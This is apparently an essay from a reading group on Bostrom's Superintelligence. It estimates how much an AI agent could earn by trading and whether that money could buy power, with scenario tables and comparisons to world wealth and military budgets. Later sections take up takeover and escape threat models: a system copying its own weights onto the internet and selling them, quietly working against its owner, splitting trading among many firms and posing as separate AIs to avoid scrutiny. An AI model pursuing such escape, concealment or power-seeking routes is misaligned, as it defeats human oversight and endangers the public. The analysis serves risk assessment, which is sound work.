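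An agent could also enter markets too small for today's firms. Kadan and Manela found that a year of perfect next-day forecasts was worth about $1m for the median American stock. An analyst who captures a fifth of that value but costs $500,000 a year would lose money covering one such company. An agent that can read every company's accounts for almost nothing could cover them all.

But this would add very little in American shares. Kadan and Manela's data cover about 2,700 stocks on a typical day, and forecasts for the less valuable half are worth at most $1m a year each, or about $1.35bn altogether. Small bond issues and other obscure markets might offer more, but nobody has added up what a good forecaster could earn there.

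### The total after one, five and ten years

If an agent takes a share q of a yearly pool P for n years, its total profit is q × P × n. If it reinvests each year's profit at a return r, it ends with

q × P × [(1 + r)ⁿ − 1] ÷ r.

The formula assumes that each year's profit arrives at the end of the year. Earning $150bn a year for ten years gives $1.5tn, or about $1.9tn if the profits are reinvested with r at 5%. That 5% is the return from passively holding assets. The agent can't also earn its trading return on the reinvested profits, because the size of the pool already limits its trading profits.

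Amounts in the table are in billions of dollars. In the last column, the pool halves after the third year and the agent still reinvests at 5%.

| Yearly pool and share taken | 1 year | 5 years | 5 years, reinvested | 10 years | 10 years, reinvested | 10 years, pool halves |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low ($150bn), 10% | 15 | 75 | 83 | 150 | 189 | 128 |
| Low, 50% | 75 | 375 | 414 | 750 | 943 | 638 |
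| Low, 90% | 135 | 675 | 746 | 1,350 | 1,698 | 1,148 |
| Central ($350bn), 10% | 35 | 175 | 193 | 350 | 440 | 298 |
| Central, 50% | 175 | 875 | 967 | 1,750 | 2,201 | 1,489 |
| Central, 90% | 315 | 1,575 | 1,741 | 3,150 | 3,962 | 2,680 |
| High ($700bn), 10% | 70 | 350 | 387 | 700 | 880 | 595 |
| High, 50% | 350 | 1,750 | 1,934 | 3,500 | 4,402 | 2,977 |
| High, 90% | 630 | 3,150 | 3,481 | 6,300 | 7,924 | 5,359 |

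A share of 10% is the most plausible, since Jane Street already takes more than 5%. To take 50%, an agent would have to be more dominant across all markets than any firm has yet been even among non-bank trading firms.

An agent would need to do more than forecast to take a 90% share. Hedge funds' excess returns and the part of banks' and trading firms' income that comes from prediction make up roughly 60% to 75% of the central pool. To take much more than that, the agent would have to replace the banks that pension funds and manufacturers trade with.

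The constant pool is a simplification. A dominant agent would probably shrink the pool by raising the cost of trading or by correcting the mistakes it profits from. If the pool halves after three years, the ten-year total with reinvestment falls by about a third. The pool could also grow as markets do, or jump in a volatile year. The table leaves out the larger, one-off gains an agent might make by foreseeing price changes years ahead.

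This estimate also does not account for tax. A journalist estimating the fortune of Robert Mercer, a former head of Renaissance, for Financial Advisor assumed that he paid about 40% tax on Medallion's trading profits. At that rate, an agent that took half of the central pool for ten years would keep $1.05tn instead of $1.75tn, before any reinvestment.

### Starting with little money

Every row of the table assumes that the agent has enough capital from the first day. Jane Street is a rough guide to how much it would need. At the end of 2024, Jane Street's owners had $29.9bn in the firm, which was 74% of its trading capital, so the total was about $40bn. Its revenue the next year was about the same. At that ratio, the agent would need about $175bn of capital to win $175bn a year.

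That may be too low, because not all trading uses capital so efficiently. Hedge funds use nearly $5tn of their investors' money to earn their share of the pool, about $144bn a year on average. A much better forecaster would need less capital, but a position that takes a year to pay off ties up far more of it than one that takes a minute.

The owners' capital at Jane Street grew from $3.8bn to $29.9bn in five years, or about 51% a year. The next table shows what an agent would earn if its capital grew by 50% or 100% a year until its profits reached $175bn, half of the central pool. It excludes any return on capital the agent no longer needs for trading.

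| Starting capital | 5 years at 50% | 5 years at 100% | 10 years at 50% | 10 years at 100% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $100m | $0.7bn | $3bn | $6bn | $102bn |
| $1bn | $7bn | $31bn | $57bn | $605bn |
| $10bn | $66bn | $310bn | $549bn | $1,185bn |

With enough capital from the start, the agent would make $875bn in five years and $1,750bn in ten. If it started with $1bn and grew at roughly Jane Street's pace, it would make less than 4% of the ten-year amount.

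An agent can grow faster with other people's money. The hedge fund Situational Awareness launched in 2024 with a few hundred million dollars and reached about $20bn in assets by June 2026, according to Protos' *Former FTX member Leopold Aschenbrenner’s $20B AI fund blows up* (2026). By then it had returned 1,551% since launch. If it began with $300m, that return would have turned the original money into about $5bn, so new investors must have supplied much of the rest. But clients keep most of the gains on their money and can withdraw it.

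The fund also borrowed heavily. Financial Express' *439% returns made him an AI investing star* (2026) puts its leverage at roughly four times its investors' capital. At that leverage, a 17% fall in the shares wipes out about two-thirds of the capital, which is roughly what the fund lost in July 2026. The fund had to sell its listed shares, but the original investors would still have had more than five times their money after that loss.

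Losses can slow a firm's growth even when nobody forces it to sell. After Jane Street lost about $15bn in the same month, it cut much of its risk in the areas where it had lost money and scaled back other strategies too, according to an internal note quoted by Doherty and colleagues.

A small account can grow much faster than a large one, because its orders barely move prices. At 2% a day, over 252 trading days a year, $1m becomes $147m after one year and $21.6bn after two. If an agent could trade that well, starting small would delay it by only two or three years. But 2% a day is about ten times Medallion's rate, since 66% a year is equivalent to about 0.2% a day. Nor could the agent keep up 2% a day through the third year, because it would have to win more than $3tn that year, over four times the high estimate of the pool.

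## Judging the sum against world wealth, output and budgets

An agent that won half of the central pool every year for ten years and reinvested its profits would have about $2.2tn, roughly the size of Norway's oil fund. One year's winnings, $175bn, would have covered Russia's military spending in 2024. But the ten-year total would be less than half a percent of what the world's households own. Whether the sum is strategically significant depends on what its owner wants to buy and who can prevent the purchase.

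### Yearly amounts and accumulated wealth

The world produced $118.35tn of goods and services in 2025, according to the World Bank data in FRED's *Gross Domestic Product for World* (2026). Voronoi's *The $128 Trillion Global Economy* (2026) puts output for 2026 at just over $128tn, using forecasts from the IMF's *World Economic Outlook* (2026). The United States accounts for $32.6tn of that and China for $21.6tn.

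The central pool of $350bn is 0.3% of world output in 2025, or about what the world produces in 26 hours. The percentage only gives a sense of scale, because trading profits mostly move money from one person to another and aren't part of output the way car production is.

Government budgets are also yearly amounts. The American federal government spent about $7tn in its 2025 fiscal year. The Stockholm International Peace Research Institute estimates that the world's governments spent about $2.7tn on their militaries in 2024, including about $1tn by the United States, $314bn by China and $149bn by Russia. Many countries have raised their military budgets since then.

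Household wealth is a stock, measured at a point in time. UBS's *Global Wealth Report 2026* (2026) sorts adults into four bands by their wealth after debts, and the wealth in those bands adds up to $518tn at the end of 2025. UBS covers 56 markets that hold more than 92% of the world's wealth, so the full total could be as high as $563tn. The $140tn of listed shares assumed earlier overlaps with this figure because households own many of those shares directly.

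It is easy to make the pool look trivial by dividing one year's trading profit by total wealth. The result is 0.07%, but households took generations to accumulate that wealth, and traders win the pool in one year. A fairer comparison is with the growth in wealth over a year. UBS reports growth of 10.8% in 2025, which implies an increase of about $50tn, and the central pool is 0.7% of that. (Part of the increase came from the dollar's fall, which made wealth in other currencies look larger.)

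Comparing a fortune with a yearly budget exaggerates what the fortune can buy, because the budget must be funded again every year. A fortune of $2.2tn is more than twice what the United States spends on its military in a year, but it would fund a military of that size for only a little over two years.

### The scenarios against each yardstick

The upper part of the table compares one year's winnings with yearly amounts. The lower part assumes profits are reinvested at 5% and compares the fortune after ten years with what other people own today.

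| Yardstick | Size | Low pool, 10% share | Central pool, 10% | Central pool, 50% | High pool, 90% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **One year's winnings** | | **$15bn** | **$35bn** | **$175bn** | **$630bn** |
| World output | $118tn | 0.01% | 0.03% | 0.15% | 0.5% |
| US federal spending | $7tn | 0.2% | 0.5% | 2.5% | 9% |
| World military spending | $2.7tn | 0.6% | 1.3% | 6.5% | 23% |
| US military spending | $1tn | 1.5% | 3.5% | 18% | 63% |
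| Capital spending of four large technology companies | $725bn | 2% | 5% | 24% | 87% |
| **Fortune after ten years** | | **$189bn** | **$440bn** | **$2.2tn** | **$7.9tn** |
| World's listed shares | $140tn | 0.1% | 0.3% | 1.6% | 5.7% |
| Household wealth | $518tn | 0.04% | 0.08% | 0.4% | 1.5% |
| Wealth of all billionaires | $15.8tn | 1.2% | 2.8% | 14% | 50% |

The billionaires' total is UBS's estimate for 2025, reported in Weekly Echo's *Global Billionaire Wealth Reaches All-Time High In 2025* (2025). It is probably out of date, because UBS has since counted 383 more billionaires and found that their wealth rose by close to 25% on average.

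The percentages in the lower part are too high, because other people's wealth would also grow over the ten years. If household wealth grew by 5% a year, it would reach about $843tn, and the agent's $2.2tn would be 0.26% of it rather than 0.4%.

An agent that took a tenth of the low pool for ten years would have $189bn. This is the smallest of these fortunes, but it is still very large for one owner, since UBS counts only 19 people with more than $100bn.

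### What the money could pay for

About 20% of the central pool, or $70bn a year, would equal the revenue of one leading frontier AI developer. Axios's *OpenAI's annual recurring revenue nears $70B* (2026) cites unnamed people, and Reuters' *Anthropic revenue run rate tops $65 billion, source says* (2026) cites one unnamed source. Both figures are recent revenue scaled up to a full year. Because investors also fund these companies, they may spend more than they earn, so 20% of the pool might not cover one company's spending.

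Building data centres costs more. Alphabet, Amazon, Microsoft and Meta planned about $725bn of capital spending for 2026, according to Tom's Hardware's *Google, Microsoft, Meta, and Amazon capex spending to hit $725 billion in 2026*. Amazon has since raised its plan to about $220bn and Alphabet to about $200bn. The original plans average $181bn per company. An agent with half of the central pool could roughly match that average, and an agent with a tenth could pay for less than a fifth of it.

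Buying an existing developer would take longer. If investors value a company at twenty times its revenue, one with $70bn of revenue costs $1.4tn. An agent that earned half of the central pool each year would need about seven years to save that much, and by then the price might have risen.

Half of the central pool is more than Russia spent on its military in 2024, and the whole pool is slightly more than China spent. The high pool of $700bn is smaller than the American military budget.

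An agent that matched a country's military budget would not necessarily match its military strength. A dollar pays for more soldiers in Russia or China than in America, and all three countries own weapons they bought over decades. The agent would start with no weapons, and few governments would sell it any.

The AI researcher Paul Christiano used a similar comparison in the comments on *Superintelligence 7* (Grace, 2014), an earlier session of the same reading group on Bostrom's book. Readers were discussing a project with a $1bn budget. Christiano noted that if it became 1,000 times as productive, it would still be smaller than the world's militaries, and that a 10,000-fold gain would give it only a modest fraction of world output. His arithmetic still holds, since $1tn is a little over a third of what the world's militaries spend in a year.

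A trading fortune would go furthest in buying control of major companies, because a buyer usually needs only half of a company's votes. If the agent had to pay 38% above the market price, as Elon Musk did for Twitter in 2022, half of a $100bn company would cost $69bn. The agent could buy control of about 32 such companies with $2.2tn, or six with $440bn. It would then have to stop trading, because it would have spent its trading capital.

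**A tenth of world wealth** is $52tn, and no scenario in the table comes close to that. The world's billionaires together own less than a third of that amount.

Even over many decades, an agent that took the entire central pool every year would gain only a small share of the world's household wealth. Suppose the pool stays at $350bn a year, while the agent's savings and everyone else's wealth both grow by 5% a year. Relative to household wealth, each year's profit is then about 5% smaller than the last, so even an endless series of them is equivalent to only $7tn today. The agent's share would never exceed about 1.4%. If the pool grew along with wealth, the agent would reach a tenth after roughly 150 years.

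Only a sudden change in asset values could do it faster. Christiano described a company with 0.01% of the world's resources that ends up with 90% because its kind of resource, such as the capacity for AI research, abruptly becomes far more important. Its assets would have to rise about 90,000-fold in value relative to everything else. Christiano thought this was not too likely, since the change would have to be both abrupt and unexpected.

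### Whether trading could give an AI power

Bostrom lists six "superpowers" that would especially help an AI trying to take control of the world. *Superintelligence 8* summarises them as improving its own intelligence, strategy, manipulating people, hacking, developing technology, and economic productivity, which would fund the takeover. An ability counts as a superpower only if it substantially exceeds that of the rest of civilisation combined. In trading, this would mean winning more than all other traders put together, which roughly matches the scenarios where the agent takes more than half of the pool.

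Economic productivity covers far more than trading. An AI could also design products or run companies, and the pool of trading profits does not limit what it could earn from that work.

The computer scientist Ernest Davis objected to Bostrom's assumption that a large gain in intelligence must bring a correspondingly large gain in power. He pointed out that brains grew much more before humans appeared than in the last step to humans, but the earlier growth had no similar effect. Trading gives his objection some support, because in Kyle's model a trader who already knows exactly what a share is worth can't earn more by being smarter.

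Critics on AI forums argue more specifically that profitable trades stop being profitable because of price impact. The more money an AI has, the sooner it runs out of people willing to sell it underpriced shares.

The best reply is that an AI can look for more opportunities. Two hedge funds with ten employees each can earn about twice as much as one, and an AI could add the equivalent of thousands of employees by renting more computers. It could also make prices adjust faster by publishing what it finds. Some hedge funds already do this by betting against a weak company and then publishing a report on its problems.

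But the supply of opportunities is also limited. Kadan and Manela estimate that even knowing every American stock's next closing price would be worth only about $21bn a year. Once the AI understands every company, adding computers would bring in little more.

The critics are therefore right that an AI couldn't compound its money at a high rate for long, but the sum could still be important. The $350bn is what traders keep after their own orders have moved prices against them, so the estimate already allows for much of the exhaustion the critics describe.

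One reader of *Superintelligence 8* worried that a trading AI could spend trillions of dollars on research into more powerful AI. Another replied that the world would close its stock markets before letting one trader become that dominant, and that people would go back to buying shares in person and signing on paper. A third worried more about an AI that ran ships, trains and trucks, because it would know how to act in the physical world.

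Closing every stock market seems unlikely, since companies and savers need them. Authorities have milder options and use them against much less dominant traders. In July 2025, India's regulator temporarily barred Jane Street from the country's markets and made it deposit about $570m of alleged unlawful gains. Jane Street took perhaps 6% of the world pool of trading profits that year.

### Trading as seed money

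Some people think the size of the pool hardly matters, because an AI would need trading only to get started. It could spend its first profits on computers, staff or research and become powerful by other means. A profit of $1bn is less than 0.3% of the central pool, but it would be enough to rent about 46,000 AI chips for a year if each chip costs $2.50 an hour.

This view avoids the critics' objection, because a small account exhausts trades much more slowly. Its main difficulty is the time needed to earn the seed money. At 66% a year, Medallion's average return before fees, $1m takes nearly 14 years to become $1bn. It takes ten years if the money doubles every year, but less than a year and a half at 2% a day.

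Outside investors could shorten the wait, as they did for Situational Awareness. An AI with a good record might attract clients as quickly if a person or company represented it, but it couldn't freely spend its clients' money on its own projects.

The best reply to the seed-money view is that it makes trading almost irrelevant. An AI that needs $1bn could also sell software, do paid work online or steal. Once it has the money, its success depends on how good it is at research, persuasion or hacking. Its ability to trade is therefore little extra reason to worry, whether or not someone expects it to have those other skills.

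### What an escaped system could sell

An AI might already have something worth more than any trading profit it could earn quickly. Xu and Shulman (2021), in *Rogue AGI Embodies Valuable Intellectual Property*, introduce this argument by imagining an employee who leaves a trillion-dollar hedge fund with $100m, one ten-thousandth of the fund's money. Even if the employee's money doubled every year relative to the fund's, catching up would take 13 years. Doubling is a generous assumption, as a reader named Hoagy suggested. If the fund earned 5% a year and the employee 10%, catching up would take about 200 years.

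But the employee also knows the fund's trading strategies and could sell them to a competitor, so Xu and Shulman think the employee may take closer to 10% of the fund's value than 0.01%.

A 2024 lawsuit gives some support to the 10% figure. Jane Street sued two former traders and their new employer, the hedge fund firm Millennium, over a strategy for trading Indian options. Jane Street said the strategy had earned it about $1bn in 2023, roughly a tenth of the firm's trading revenue that year, and that profits from the strategy had halved after the traders left. The defendants denied wrongdoing, and the parties later settled.

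Xu and Shulman then imagine a company, Alpha, that spends $1tn to train an AI system called Alice. Alice copies itself onto the internet. It has far less money and hardware than Alpha, but it has its own weights, the numbers that training produced and that determine what the system can do. A rival company, Beta, could use them to offer the same service as Alpha. Xu and Shulman estimate what Beta would pay in three steps:

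1. A monopoly on models like Alice is worth one to three times the cost of training, or $1tn to $3tn.
2. Competition between Alpha and Beta halves the profits, leaving $0.5tn to $1.5tn.
3. Beta expects to win 10% to 50% of the market.

Under these assumptions, the weights are worth $50bn to $750bn to Beta. Xu and Shulman put the upper end at $1.5tn, but that figure seems to leave out the halving in the second step.

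Selling an agent's weights would bring in a one-off payment, whereas trading profits recur. An agent with half of the central pool would earn $50bn in about three and a half months and $750bn in a little over four years, but only once it had enough capital to trade on that scale. Selling its weights could provide that capital. An agent that started with $50bn and grew its capital by 50% a year would make about $330bn in its first five years, compared with $66bn if it started with $10bn.

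Xu and Shulman also claim that if investors see how valuable AI will become, they will invest in it until the market for such models is a moderate fraction of the world's wealth, and that the weights will be worth a moderate fraction of that market. Even 1% of household wealth is $5.2tn, more than twice what an agent would have after taking half of the central pool for ten years.

Ben Pace, commenting on the post, objected that competition can cut profits by much more than half. Two sellers can keep undercutting each other until the price barely covers the cost of production, and copying software costs very little. Xu replied that he wasn't sure how this would work out in practice. The objection weakens the estimate, but even if competition removed 90% of the profits instead of half, the weights would still be worth $10bn to $150bn to Beta.

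Beta would also have to trust a seller that had escaped from its owner, and use the weights without being caught. Xu and Shulman point out that Beta might be in a country where export controls had kept Alpha's technology out, in which case the sale would make the whole market larger. Even then, Alice would be creating a competitor. If Beta used its copy to trade, the two copies would look for the same mistakes in the same prices, and neither could profit from the other.

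Two other readers rejected measuring a conflict by resources at all. Donald Hobson argued that an AI with very little money could sabotage a company, steal from it, or divert assets that the company still appears to own. Daniel Kokotajlo added that Alpha's own copy of Alice might refuse to cooperate, or quietly work against the company. He compared Alice to the sixteenth-century Spanish and Portuguese conquerors, who defeated much larger forces than their own.

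The conquerors are weaker evidence than they seem because, as readers of *Superintelligence 7* pointed out, the Spanish in the Americas had many local allies and European diseases had killed many of their opponents. Kokotajlo answered that an AI could also find allies. If he and Hobson are right, no estimate of trading profits can show that an AI would be harmless, because an AI that could take over the world by such means wouldn't need the money.

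### Turning money into power

The scenarios so far have assumed that the agent keeps its winnings and can spend them freely. It would probably owe tax on them, perhaps at the 40% rate used earlier. Tax authorities may also dispute how much a trader owes. In 2021, current and former executives of Renaissance agreed to pay as much as $7bn to settle a dispute about the tax on Medallion's gains.

An AI would also need a person or a company to hold its accounts, because banks and brokers have to identify their customers. The account holder could keep the money, report the AI to the authorities, or hand everything over if a court ordered it.

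Disclosure rules make it hard to buy a large company quietly. An investor who acquires more than 5% of a listed American company and may want to influence it must disclose the stake within five business days. The deadline was ten days when Musk started buying Twitter shares in 2022, and he missed it. The SEC later alleged that the delay had saved him at least $150m, because investors who knew about his stake would have demanded a higher price. Twitter's board first tried to stop him with a "poison pill", a plan that lets other shareholders buy new shares at a discount if one investor's stake grows too large. It then accepted his offer of $44bn.

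Some companies aren't for sale at any price. Mark Zuckerberg holds most of the votes at Meta through a special class of shares, so an agent that bought every other share still wouldn't control it. Governments can also block a sale that the owners want. In 2018 President Trump stopped the chip maker Broadcom from buying its competitor Qualcomm for $117bn, citing national security.

Traders can lose their profits even after a trade is made. In March 2022, the price of nickel more than doubled within hours on the London Metal Exchange, and the exchange cancelled about $12bn of that day's trades. Jane Street and the hedge fund firm Elliott sued over their lost profits, but the High Court sided with the exchange. Governments can also freeze money whose ownership is undisputed. In late February 2022, days after Russia invaded Ukraine, Western governments froze about $300bn of the Russian central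 bank's reserves. Russia couldn't get that money back despite being a nuclear power, so a trading firm would have little chance of recovering frozen profits.

Christiano expected governments to go further than freezing accounts if they had to. He thought others were much more likely to seize an economically dominant firm's assets by force than to let the firm start taking the world's resources without serious consequences.

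Money has still bought considerable political influence. Musk bought Twitter, one of the world's main places for political discussion, for $44bn, a quarter of what an agent with half of the central pool would win in a year. Influence over elections costs even less. Candidates, parties and outside groups spent about $16bn on the 2024 American federal elections, less than half of what an agent with 10% of the central pool would win in a year. Musk alone spent more than $250m, and afterwards led a government cost-cutting effort for about four months.

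A fortune of this size can also bring very little control. Norway's oil fund owns about 1.5% of the world's listed shares, but its rules limit it to a small minority of the votes in any one company. The fund accepts those limits because its purpose is to save for Norway's future. An agent that wanted control would concentrate its money in far fewer companies, and would then attract much more attention from regulators and governments.

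Smaller sums are easier to hide. The traders who used stolen press releases made more than $100m over about five years before the SEC charged them. One reader of *Superintelligence 7* suggested that an AI could create other AIs that appeared to be separate, so that nobody would hold it responsible for what they did. It might similarly divide its trading among many firms. This would be much easier with $1bn than with $175bn a year, which would require a thousand firms to make $175m each. The obstacles to turning money into power are therefore greater for an agent that tries to take much of the pool than for one that only wants seed money.
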